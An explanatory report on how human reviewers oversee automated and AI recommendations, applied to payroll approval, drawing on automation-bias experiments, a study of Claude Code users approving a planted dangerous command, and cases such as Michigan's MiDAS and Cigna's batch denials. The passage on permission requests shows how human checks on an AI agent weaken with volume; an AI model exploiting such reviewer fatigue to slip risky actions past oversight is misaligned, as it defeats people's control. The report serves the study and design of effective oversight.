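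Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a simulated search of airport luggage, participants missed 7% of targets, such as weapons or tools, when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in 100 did. People who almost never find anything become quicker to conclude that there is nothing to find. In 2013, Wolfe and two colleagues added test cases to radiologists' normal breast cancer screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a set where half showed cancer. Neither study involved AI, so rarity alone can make trained people who take the task seriously miss more.

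The best evidence on rare AI errors comes from software development. In manual mode, Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs computer code, must request the user's permission before many actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. As with payroll approvals, a high rate alone is little evidence of how well people review, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

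Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. At 36 seconds per proposal, the payroll reviewer reaches 50 proposals in half an hour.

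These numbers warrant caution, partly because Anthropic published them to justify replacing the permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own. And Anthropic doesn't say whether each tester met the dangerous command at a randomly chosen point. If not, the catch rate may have fallen from 17% to 5% partly because the testers who got through 50 requests tended to be those who click quickly. Even so, a catch rate of 17% near the start of a session is very low for a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous.

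According to Anthropic, users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission requests switched off. A button that approves all remaining changes would similarly let a payroll reviewer avoid approving each one.

### Time pressure

Some evidence supports giving reviewers more time. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people stayed closer to an AI's initial suggestion when they had less time to decide. In the emissions experiment itself, the simple correlation between time spent and accuracy was close to zero. After the researchers accounted for age, attitudes and other individual differences, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

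Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds). If they had generally stopped to investigate when they suspected a problem, the wrong suggestions should have taken longer. Perhaps many never suspected one, or could quickly confirm a mismatch once they saw it.

The doctors in the Pakistani trial had 75 minutes for six cases, or 12.5 minutes each, and bad advice still lowered their scores. So having enough time doesn't by itself make people check. But too little time can make checking impossible, and payroll reviewers may well have too little. The crowdworkers took 48 seconds on average for each of the last seven tables, with the source on the same screen. The payroll reviewer has 36 seconds and may need to open a timesheet in another system first.

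The effort of checking may matter as much as the time allowed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. By that logic, a reviewer will check a bank account number for typos if the worker's form is one click away, but will trust the software on a retroactive raise that spans three tax periods, even though the software is more likely to be wrong there.

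### Expertise

Experience helped the radiologists when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced ones gave the correct rating only 45.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the inexperienced. When the suggestion was correct, the two groups were almost level, at 82.3% and 79.7%. An employer that looked only at ordinary results, where the software is nearly always right, would hardly notice the difference between a novice reviewer and an expert.

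The nearest field evidence comes from accounting. Choi and Xie surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI accounting software. According to Stanford's business school, senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped, whereas junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the system had marked it as uncertain. Bookkeeping is much closer to payroll than mammography is, but the accountants were not randomly assigned to senior and junior roles. Senior staff may also handle different clients or have more authority to change an entry.

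The accounting result also suggests that a warning helps only someone who knows what to do about it. A junior payroll clerk who sees "low confidence" beside a tax correction may be unable to work out the correct figure. Accepting the software's answer may then seem safer than guessing.

Expertise in AI itself seems to protect people less. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect them. In the hiring experiment, neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI hiring tools predicted who would resist the biased recommendations.

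Attitudes toward AI mattered more in the emissions experiment. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a more favorable view of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. This could be a problem for employers if the people who volunteer to run a new AI tool are also the ones who like it most.

### A good track record

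A payroll tool that has been right for months earns trust, and some of that trust is deserved. Researchers disagree about how quickly people form it. In the mammography experiment, the first ten suggestions were always right, to make the system credible. Every radiologist saw them, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the later mistakes. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of early accuracy directly by making the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and found no meaningful difference in how people handled the next seven. But they also cite an earlier study by Nourani and colleagues in which users who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors.

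These results are compatible if three suggestions are too few to change anyone's mind. A payroll reviewer sees 400 in each run, or more than 10,000 a year. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show how seeing that many affects a person.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, presents an economic model in which people put less effort into checking an AI as it improves, because checking is less often useful. A very good AI and its user can therefore perform worse together than a mediocre AI and a user who stays attentive. Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who reviewed 44 resumes with AI help of varying quality. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each resume and judged the candidates less accurately.

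Reviewers have less incentive to check carefully as the tool becomes more accurate. Suppose a proper check of a payroll proposal takes five minutes. If one proposal in 50 is wrong, a reviewer spends a little over four hours checking for every error she finds, on average. If the vendor improves the tool so that only one in 500 is wrong, she spends almost 42 hours, and most people would find it hard to stay alert for that long.

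The improved software is still the better choice for the employer unless its remaining errors are much more costly, or the reviewer also starts missing problems that the software was never designed to find. A reviewer who catches 75% of the original software's errors lets through 2 wrong changes per run, while one who catches none of the improved software's errors lets through 0.8 on average.

### Accountability

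Employers often hope that reviewers will be more careful if their names are on the approval. Skitka, Mosier and their colleague tested something similar in 2000, again with students and a simulated flight task. Students held accountable for accuracy or for overall performance made fewer errors of both omission and commission. In an earlier experiment with professional pilots, telling the pilots that they were accountable made little difference, but those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more.

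Small financial rewards don't seem to produce that feeling. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%, and accuracy didn't improve. A larger or more certain reward might have worked. Participants may also have been trying as hard as they could already, in which case no reward would have made up for not knowing the emissions rules.

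How reviewers behave probably depends a great deal on what they are held accountable for. A payroll manager usually hears about a late pay run on the same day, from everyone, but she may hear about a wrong deduction weeks later, from one worker, or never. If her performance review mentions only punctuality, she is accountable for approving pay runs on time but not for catching errors.

A second approver may catch fewer additional errors than expected. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who have seen the same suggestion can overstate the quality of their work, because the suggestion may have misled all of them in the same way. If two approvers each missed 20% of wrong changes independently, both would miss only 4%. But if both see the same fluent explanation and neither opens the timesheet, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the share they both miss could be close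 to 20%.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also rely too little on an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm err became reluctant to use it, even when it performed better than humans did, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Choi and Xie observed both problems among less experienced accountants. CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives, quotes them as saying that these accountants may rely on the AI when its confidence is low or make too little use of its suggestions.

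For example, in one table in the emissions experiment, the suggested figure for BlackBerry was correct, but participants needed to know about two different methods of counting emissions from electricity to see why. 79% of them rejected it. They lacked the same kind of knowledge here as when they accepted figures that broke the rules. Similarly, a payroll reviewer who doesn't understand retroactive tax adjustments may approve incorrect ones and reject correct ones.

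In payroll, wrongly rejecting a change can leave a worker underpaid. In the worked example, a suspicious reviewer who rejects 5% of the correct proposals blocks about 20 of them while trying to stop 8 bad ones. The skeptics in the emissions experiment did better partly because more than half of the suggestions were wrong. With an error rate of 2%, the same level of suspicion could do more harm than good, depending on how soon someone reviews the rejected items. A wrong rejection does little harm if a specialist reviews it the same day, but a delay until the next payroll run may leave a worker short of money for rent.

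People can still tell some good advice from bad. Crowdworkers with a few minutes of training caught about four in five of the errors that they could see by comparing two numbers. In the hiring experiment, participants chose the unsuitable candidate in 15% of all trials. They would have done so a third of the time if they had taken the AI's two choices and picked a third candidate at random, so they were evidently reading the resumes to some extent. Claude Code users refused only 3% of individual permission requests, but they rejected 39% of the plans that the tool presented before starting work. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they caught errors, but it does show that people who approve nearly everything in one format can be quite demanding in another.

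In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, people working with AI did better on average than people working alone, but worse on average than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as approving a pay change does. Combinations did better when the human alone outperformed the AI alone. A reviewer who has information the software lacks, for example that the warehouse stayed open late on Thursday, is in a good position to add value, unlike one who sees only what the software shows her.

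### What carries over to payroll

Payroll has a large advantage over medicine and hiring because a reviewer can recalculate net pay and compare it with the recommended amount to the cent. Thomson Reuters, which sells tax and accounting software, reports payroll commentator Lettink's view that payroll outcomes are either right or wrong. In that respect the emissions experiment is the better guide to payroll, and its results of 82% and 77% are encouraging.

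Recalculating pay shows only whether the amount follows from the hours and the rate, not whether the worker was there for those hours or whether the rate in the system matches the contract. To catch those errors, the reviewer needs the source records or knowledge of the workplace. A reviewer at a company of 5,000 can't remember who worked late, as the owner of a business with ten employees might.

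Most of the other conditions in payroll are worse than in the experiments. Errors are rarer, batches are longer, and the payment deadline is legally binding. The table shows how many of the 8 wrong changes the reviewer would stop if she matched various experimental results. These figures illustrate the range and are not forecasts.

| If the reviewer performed like | Catch rate | Wrong changes stopped, out of 8 |
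|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers looking for mistyped numbers | 82% | 6.6 |
| Crowdworkers looking for broken rules | 31% | 2.5 |
| Claude Code testers, on average | 13.6% | 1.1 |
| Claude Code testers after 50 or more requests | About 5% | 0.4 |

Payroll specialists have some protections that participants in the experiments lacked. They know the rules better than crowdworkers do, the money is real, and they see many of the same workers every two weeks. They also get some feedback because underpaid workers complain, but overpaid workers mostly don't, so reviewers will learn to look for underpayments more than overpayments.

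In Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *As AI makes workplace decisions, who's actually accountable?*, Helena Almeida, a lawyer at the payroll provider ADP Canada, worries that reviewers are becoming approvers because fast, polished output makes them too willing to assume the AI is right. She gives no measurements, but an employer could get some by comparing what reviewers approved in its own pay runs with the errors found later.

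The recent experiments mainly tested errors of commission. For errors of omission, such as missing wrong payslips for which the software proposes nothing, the closest parallel is still a 1990s flight simulation in which students missed 41% of the events their aid failed to announce. Those students could see the relevant gauges throughout, whereas the payroll reviewer never opens those payslips.

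## How approval became a formality in real institutions

In the experiments, people reviewed recommendations for a few minutes or hours, and the researchers knew which ones were wrong. Institutions run approval steps for years, and often nobody learns which recommendations were wrong until an outsider asks. Michigan's unemployment agency, the health insurer Cigna, Poland's job centers and a US hospital employer all kept a person somewhere in the process. As far as the public record shows, all four used fixed rules rather than machine learning. Their cases are still relevant to AI-influenced payroll, because a reviewer with too many cases and too few records faces much the same problem whatever software made the recommendation.

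### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to look for fraud in unemployment claims. If a claim did not match the wages an employer had reported, the system could find the claimant guilty of fraud and assess a penalty without anyone at the agency looking at the case. It referred other cases to an investigator. Michigan is unusually informative because the same software ran both with and without a person involved.

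The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). An explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives an error rate of 93% for the system, but that figure comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

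The agency didn't assign cases to the investigators at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that the investigators prevented about half of the errors. A reversal also doesn't mean that the claimant was owed the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud.

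The investigators did more than click a button. *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), an earlier agency statement, describes their involvement as work by agency staff and contact with the claimant. Many of their findings were still reversed, and *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report covering 6,872 reversals, gives the reasons. The last column below is an interpretation that does not come from the agency.

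| Reason for the reversal | Share of reversals | Could the investigator have found it in the file? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% | No, because it takes weekly wages from the employer |
| The agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% | No |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | Not at the time |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | Probably |
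| The appeals body sent the case back | 0.5% | Unclear |

Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Her employer reported $6,500 for the quarter. Averaging spread that evenly across all 13 weeks, at $500 a week, so she appeared to have been working while she claimed benefits. An investigator who had only the quarterly total could check the arithmetic and confirm the accusation.

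The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. The agency then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often didn't supply them, so some of the reversed findings may have been correct.

The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015. It said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Claimants who sued over the damage also won a $20 million settlement, after nearly nine years by the Ford School's count. The agency also reached an agreement in a separate federal lawsuit, and said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) that the terms reflected reforms it had already made. The main reform was to have trained staff review every potential fraud case. That is a large improvement on the computer alone, but staff had already worked on the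 22,589 cases in the second group.

### Cigna's batch denials

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. More than a decade ago, Cigna drew up a list, known as PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. If a claim matches the list, Cigna's software approves payment. If it doesn't, the software proposes a denial and sends it to one of Cigna's doctors.

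ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Company documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

Nobody outside Cigna knows how many of the denials were wrong. ProPublica followed one denial, for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The patient, a physician, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test had just found one. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so the number of successful appeals is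 a poor measure of the error rate.

Denying claims in batches also made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse small claims. The company had previously paid many of these because processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and expected about 17,800 more denials a year, saving roughly $2.4 million. That is around $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review would have cost, so the plan made financial sense only if the doctor spent almost no time on each one.

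Cigna disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that saying its doctors rejected claims without examining them was "incorrect", that it had built the system to speed up payment, and that patients had already received the care in question. Cigna (2025) denied in its answer to a lawsuit that PxDx is an "algorithm". Danas and Tishyevich's *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by lawyers for both sides, records Cigna's position that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. According to Cigna, a doctor could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. This list doesn't include the patient's medical records. Cigna's best defense is probably that a written coverage policy can often be applied without those records, and that its doctors would reverse a denial if a patient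 supplied more information on appeal.

The litigation is unresolved. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' claim for benefits because nothing they cited in their plans guaranteed coverage or ruled out a system like PxDx. He let them continue with claims that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and violated California's law on unfair business practices. On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million members, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed for both sides in August, proposed that Cigna respond by January 11, 2027 and the plaintiffs reply by March 15. Another group of patients is pursuing similar claims in Connecticut.

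### Poland's job centers

From 2014, clerks in Polish job centers filled in a 24-item questionnaire about each unemployed person. Software scored each answer from 0 to 8, added up the scores with fixed weights, and recommended one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. People in the third profile, about 30% of the total, could get very little. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) found that the unemployed had no right of appeal.

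The clerk could see the recommended profile and change it, but could not see the formula. Internal ministry documents later showed that officials had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others, although the law referred to matching help to individual needs. No clerk could have noticed this tuning by considering one person at a time, however carefully.

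Clerks at Polish job centers changed the profiling system's result in just under 1 case in 100, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by a researcher who studied the system. Later research put the share below 4%. Many clerks were evidently accepting recommendations they did not value, since 44% of job centers in the government's own evaluation called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Teaching clerks to be more skeptical of the software would therefore not have helped much.

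Some clerks who disagreed with the software instead chose questionnaire answers that would produce the profile they wanted, so the software recorded no disagreement. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) likewise reports that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to meet the unemployed person's expectations, while for many others the computer's decision was final. A payroll reviewer can do much the same by editing a timesheet until the software stops flagging it. The approval log would then show no disagreement, and the employer would learn nothing about where its tool goes wrong.

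The ministry kept the scoring rules secret, saying that people would manipulate their answers if they knew them. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the rules by going to court. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system, and the government abandoned it the following year. The court objected that parliament, rather than a minister, should have specified which personal data the tool could use, and its objection did not concern the clerks' habit of accepting the tool's results.

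### Automatic meal-break deductions

Many US employers set their timekeeping software to subtract an unpaid meal break, usually 30 minutes, from every shift above a certain length. Federal wage rules allow this if the worker is actually free of duties during the break. *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Wilneida Negrón, lists automatic deductions and edits to recorded time among the software settings that can quietly change what people earn.

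A federal appeals court decided a dispute about such a deduction in 2012, in *White v. Baptist Memorial Health Care*. Margaret White was an emergency nurse who ate when the work allowed, but the system deducted a meal break from her longer shifts whether or not she took one. Her employer told staff to record missed breaks in an exception log, and it paid White when she did. She eventually stopped using the log. She told supervisors that she was missing breaks, but not that she was going unpaid for them. The employer argued that it had given her a way to claim the money, and the court agreed, ruling that an employer could not be liable for work it had no reason to know was unpaid.

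The deduction was small and frequent. A nurse who earns $25 an hour and works through her half-hour break in three shifts a week loses an hour and a half of pay each week, or $1,950 over a year. A supervisor who approves her timecard sees an ordinary shift with an ordinary break. To fix the error, the supervisor has to remember that the ward was too busy for anyone to eat and act before the pay run closes.

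White's case depended on her own failure to report missed breaks rather than on a supervisor's signature, so it is weaker evidence about reviewers than the other three. It does show the effect of treating the software's assumption as the record unless someone objects. White had to make an entry every time she missed a break, but her employer did not have to confirm that she had taken one.

### Why people rarely refused

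Research on failed oversight, including the experiments, has concentrated on how people think. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish tool, also considers the circumstances in which they work. It identifies factors in policy, organization, professionalism and technology that shaped how clerks supervised the tool. Such circumstances explain much of what happened in the four cases, with no need to assume that anyone was lazy or gullible.

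Speed targets are the most obvious of them. Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. For a different task, deciding whether to approve expensive treatment in advance, the company's dashboards set a "handle time" of four minutes, according to a ProPublica follow-up republished by PNHP, a physicians' group that campaigns for national health insurance. Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her that they could not do the cases well in that time. She also alleged that speed affected raises and bonuses. Cigna said the scores did not track individual doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading*. In payroll, the deadline may rush reviewers in the same way, even without a dashboard.

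Refusing also took more effort than agreeing, because Polish clerks had to justify changing a profile but not accepting it. AlgorithmWatch adds that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. A clerk who accepted the computer's profile could blame the computer. Payroll software could require a written reason for approvals as well as rejections, but the worked example would then need 400 written reasons in every pay run.

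Even conscientious review was ineffective when reviewers lacked the necessary records. The Michigan investigators had staff time and could contact claimants, but the weekly wage records that would have settled most of the reversed cases were in employers' files. Doubling payroll reviewers' time would probably be similarly ineffective if they still had no access to timesheets and contracts.

All of these reviewers, except perhaps the hospital's supervisors, had some formal power to say no in an individual case, but they had no power over the rule. A Michigan investigator could not abolish quarterly averaging, and a Polish clerk could not alter the 60% target. Payroll reviewers will often be in the same position. If an employer's overtime rule wrongly leaves out a bonus, a reviewer who applies the rule perfectly will approve an underpayment for everyone who earned the bonus. She needs a way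 to challenge the rule, and someone with the authority to change it has to read her objections.

### Why a payroll error may never come to light

Cigna's patients received denial letters, and Michigan's claimants learned that the state had accused them of fraud, but an underpaid worker may receive only a payslip with a slightly smaller number on it. If she complains, the employer can settle the matter by adding the missing amount to the next pay run. She has little reason to ask whether software proposed the original figure. The employer may not know either, if its log records only the approver's name.

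The employer and the company that sold the tool both have little reason to publicize a mistake, so a short list of public incidents would be weak evidence that AI payroll errors rarely get past human approval. The Federation of American Scientists memo argues that regulators cannot rely on the paycheck alone and need to see which data and rules the system used, what changed, and who made or approved the change.

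Language models may make errors even harder to discover. MiDAS repeated one mistake thousands of times, so a single ruling against quarterly averaging exposed all the resulting findings. A language model's scattered errors may have no common cause for an investigator to find.

### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 policies that call for human oversight with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which helps institutions adopt tools they could not otherwise justify.

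In the Cigna case, state laws required a doctor's review, and an electronic signature let the company say that one had taken place. A former official told ProPublica that the idea had seemed to fall into a "legal gray zone" but that Cigna's lawyers approved it. The review requirement also gave patients more grounds to sue. They base part of their surviving claim on a California law that, as they read it, reserves decisions about medical necessity for licensed physicians.

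Michigan's case is harder to interpret. If Green is right, adding staff to a bad system mainly makes it look respectable, and the 44% reversal rate among staff-reviewed findings offers some support for that. But 44% is much better than 85%. If the investigators caused even a modest part of that gap, removing them would have left thousands more people with false fraud findings.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can end up absorbing the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the attention fell on the pilots rather than on the design of the automation.

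The four cases only partly support Elish's argument. Cigna's doctors had their names on the denial letters and in the news, but the patients sued the company. Michigan's taxpayers, rather than its investigators, paid for the refunds. The Polish clerks protected themselves by agreeing with the computer, which suggests that fear of blame can lead to rubber-stamping well before anything goes wrong. Elish's description best fits the case of Margaret White, the worker who bore the consequences of the automatic deduction because she had stopped filling in a log. Employers that ask staff to check their own payslips could shift responsibility to them in the same way.

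Wage law keeps the employer liable to the worker, but it doesn't prevent the employer from disciplining the manager who approved the payroll run. Disciplining a manager who had 36 seconds to review each change would be unfair. It would also hide the cause, which is a lack of review time that her replacement would face too.

The usual reply to both arguments is that institutions should have to prove that their oversight works. Green himself proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all, show evidence that the planned oversight is effective, and submit both to public review. In the drivers' case against Uber, a court applied a similar burden after the system was in use.

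Michigan's agency could have gathered this kind of proof with a small audit. If the true reversal rate was 44%, a random sample of 200 staff-reviewed findings would have put it between about 37% and 51%. Any rate in that range would have been alarming. Once politicians demanded a review, the agency examined more than 14,000 such cases in the first months of 2017. Cigna already had the figures on speed in its own spreadsheets.

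Deciding what counts as a correct answer is difficult. Until the Department of Labor disallowed quarterly averaging, a Michigan test based on the agency's own rules would have passed investigators who applied that method faithfully. A useful test would have had to compare their findings with weekly wages and the law, and preferably someone outside the agency would have designed it. Green also wrote about governments, which can be made to answer to the public before they buy a tool. A private employer normally answers to nobody before it starts using a payroll product, so a regulator, a court, a union or the employer's own auditors would have to demand proof.

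## Designing a review that can find errors

Auditors had ways to test a manager's approval long before AI tools began proposing pay corrections. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of public companies. Its *AS 2201* covers internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. An auditor must first judge whether a control would catch an important error if someone with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as designed, and then whether this happens in practice.

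Approving a pay run can be what auditors call a management review control, in which a manager compares recorded amounts with the amounts she expected and investigates significant differences. Inspectors at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) often found that auditors had tested such reviews badly. The board's staff responded with *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11, 2013), which warns that a sign-off alone provides "little or no evidence" that a review is effective. Under the PCAOB's standard AS 2201, the strongest evidence comes from re-performance, in which the auditor repeats the check and compares the results. An employer can test its own payroll review the same way, by giving a colleague of the reviewer the same records and seeing whether she reaches the same decision.

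These standards protect investors, so they concern errors large enough to mislead someone who reads the company's accounts. A mistake on one payslip is almost never that large. An employer can use the auditors' method, but it has to look for much smaller errors.

### A raise that starts a month early

Suppose a worker's pay rises from $30 to $32 an hour on March 1, but an HR clerk enters February 1. The employer has already paid her correctly, at $30, for two February pay periods of 80 hours each. In the first March payroll run, the AI compares those payslips with the HR record and proposes back pay of 2 × 80 × $2, or $320. The arithmetic is correct, but because the date is wrong, she would receive $2,880 before tax for the new 80-hour period instead of $2,560.

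The table lists records that most employers keep. Payroll products differ in which of them a reviewer can open from the approval screen.

| Screen | What the reviewer sees | Does it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's proposal and explanation | Raise from February 1, two periods paid at the old rate, $320 owed | No |
| Timesheets | 80 hours in each period | No, the hours are right |
| Comparison with the last payslip | Gross pay up from $2,400 to $2,880 | Only if she questions the back pay |
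| HR record | Raise from February 1 | No, this is where the mistake is |
| History of changes to the HR record | The clerk entered the raise in late February and backdated it | Possibly |
| List of recent raises | Everyone else's raise starts on March 1 | Possibly |
| Signed raise letter | Raise from March 1 | Yes |

Recalculating the back pay won't reveal the error, because the reviewer will get the same $320. Checking the HR record won't reveal it either, because the AI took the wrong date from there and the dates will match. She needs to see the document authorizing the raise. An instruction to give reviewers "access to the source records" is therefore too vague, because a software designer might reasonably link only to the HR record.

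Auditors face the same problem when a manager's review depends on a system-generated report, and the PCAOB alert tells them to test the controls over the report's accuracy and completeness as well as the review itself. For raises, someone has to compare the HR record with the signed letters. This could happen during the payroll review, but it probably takes less work when HR enters the change, before any payslip depends on it.

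### Working through the review in order

The reviewer first confirms that the list of payslips is complete. If the last run had 4,990 payslips and the company has since hired 35 people and lost 25, this run should have 5,000. A draft with 4,998 is missing two people, and a tool that only examines existing payslips will not flag them. She should also know which filters produced her list. PCAOB inspectors found audit firms that had never tested the logic of the queries behind the reports they relied on. In payroll, a query that leaves out off-cycle payments would produce a list that looks complete but lacks some of the riskier items.

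Before looking at the AI's figure, the reviewer works out what the worker's pay should be. The worker earned $2,400 last time, and the worker's rate has gone up by $2, so 80 hours should now come to $2,560. The reviewer then checks the source record, a letter that confirms the new rate and gives March 1 as the start date, so she has no reason to expect back pay. When she compares her figure with the AI's $2,880, the $320 difference is obvious. If she had seen the AI's figure and its fluent explanation first, she would probably have looked for reasons why it was right.

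How accurately a reviewer can predict pay depends on the worker. A salaried employee's pay should match the expected amount to the cent, while a warehouse worker's overtime may vary by hundreds of dollars for good reasons. The alert lists this predictability as one factor in a review's precision, which is roughly its ability to find errors of the size that matters. Another factor is the level of detail at which pay is reviewed. If the 5,000 workers average $2,400 each, the pay run totals $12 million and the $320 is less than 0.003% of it. In a department of 40, it is 0.3% of the total. A manager who approves department totals and asks only about changes above 1% would never investigate it.

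The reviewer needs a threshold for deciding which differences to investigate, and in payroll it makes sense to set a different one for each type of information. A pay rate, a start date or a bank account number has an exact right answer, so any difference is worth investigating. Hours need some tolerance, or she will spend her day investigating ordinary overtime. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists excessive false alarms as one way oversight technology fails, because they contribute to alert fatigue.

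A tolerance can also hide errors that repeat. The automatic meal-break deductions that cost a nurse $1,950 a year come to $75 per pay run, which would always fall below a $100 threshold. The software should also add up small differences for each worker over several months.

Investigating a difference means finding out whether it is right, not just explaining it. The PCAOB alert treats a procedure that only identifies and explains differences as less precise than one that functions to detect misstatements. "Raise with back pay" explains the $480 increase over the last payslip, and a busy manager could stop there. If the reviewer can't settle the question before the deadline, she should be able to hold the $320 and release the rest of the worker's pay. If the proposal is correct, the worker then waits two weeks for the money, which is a real drawback but usually a smaller one than having to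 recover an overpayment.

Finally, the reviewer records her reasons in a short note, such as: "Letter gives March 1, HR record has February 1, back pay rejected, HR asked to correct the date." The request to HR matters because the AI may propose the same $320 in the next run if the record stays wrong. She doesn't need to write a note for every proposal. The software can log which documents she opened and ask for a note only when she finds a difference above the threshold. The note is better evidence of review than the log, because she can open a document without reading it.

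### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, though not in payroll. Designers call steps that make people think before accepting a recommendation "cognitive forcing". *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared several designs with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation. Others had to decide before seeing the suggestion, click a button to request it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

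When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its answer immediately followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. Participants with a forcing step followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. Both groups did worse than participants with no AI, who were right 49% of the time.

Across all questions, the forcing step made no significant difference. Participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Judging by these averages, participants with the forcing step did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. The gap may be due to chance, but one that size would matter in payroll, where nearly all proposals are correct.

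The three forcing designs performed about equally well, so an employer can choose between them by how much of the reviewer's time they take. A 30-second wait before each of 400 proposals takes 3 hours and 20 minutes of her four hours. She could use the wait to read the raise letter, but if the letter isn't on her screen, the delay will probably achieve little. Writing down an expected amount first might take 20 seconds per proposal, or a little over two hours for all 400. Neither is practical for every item, but both could work for a short list.

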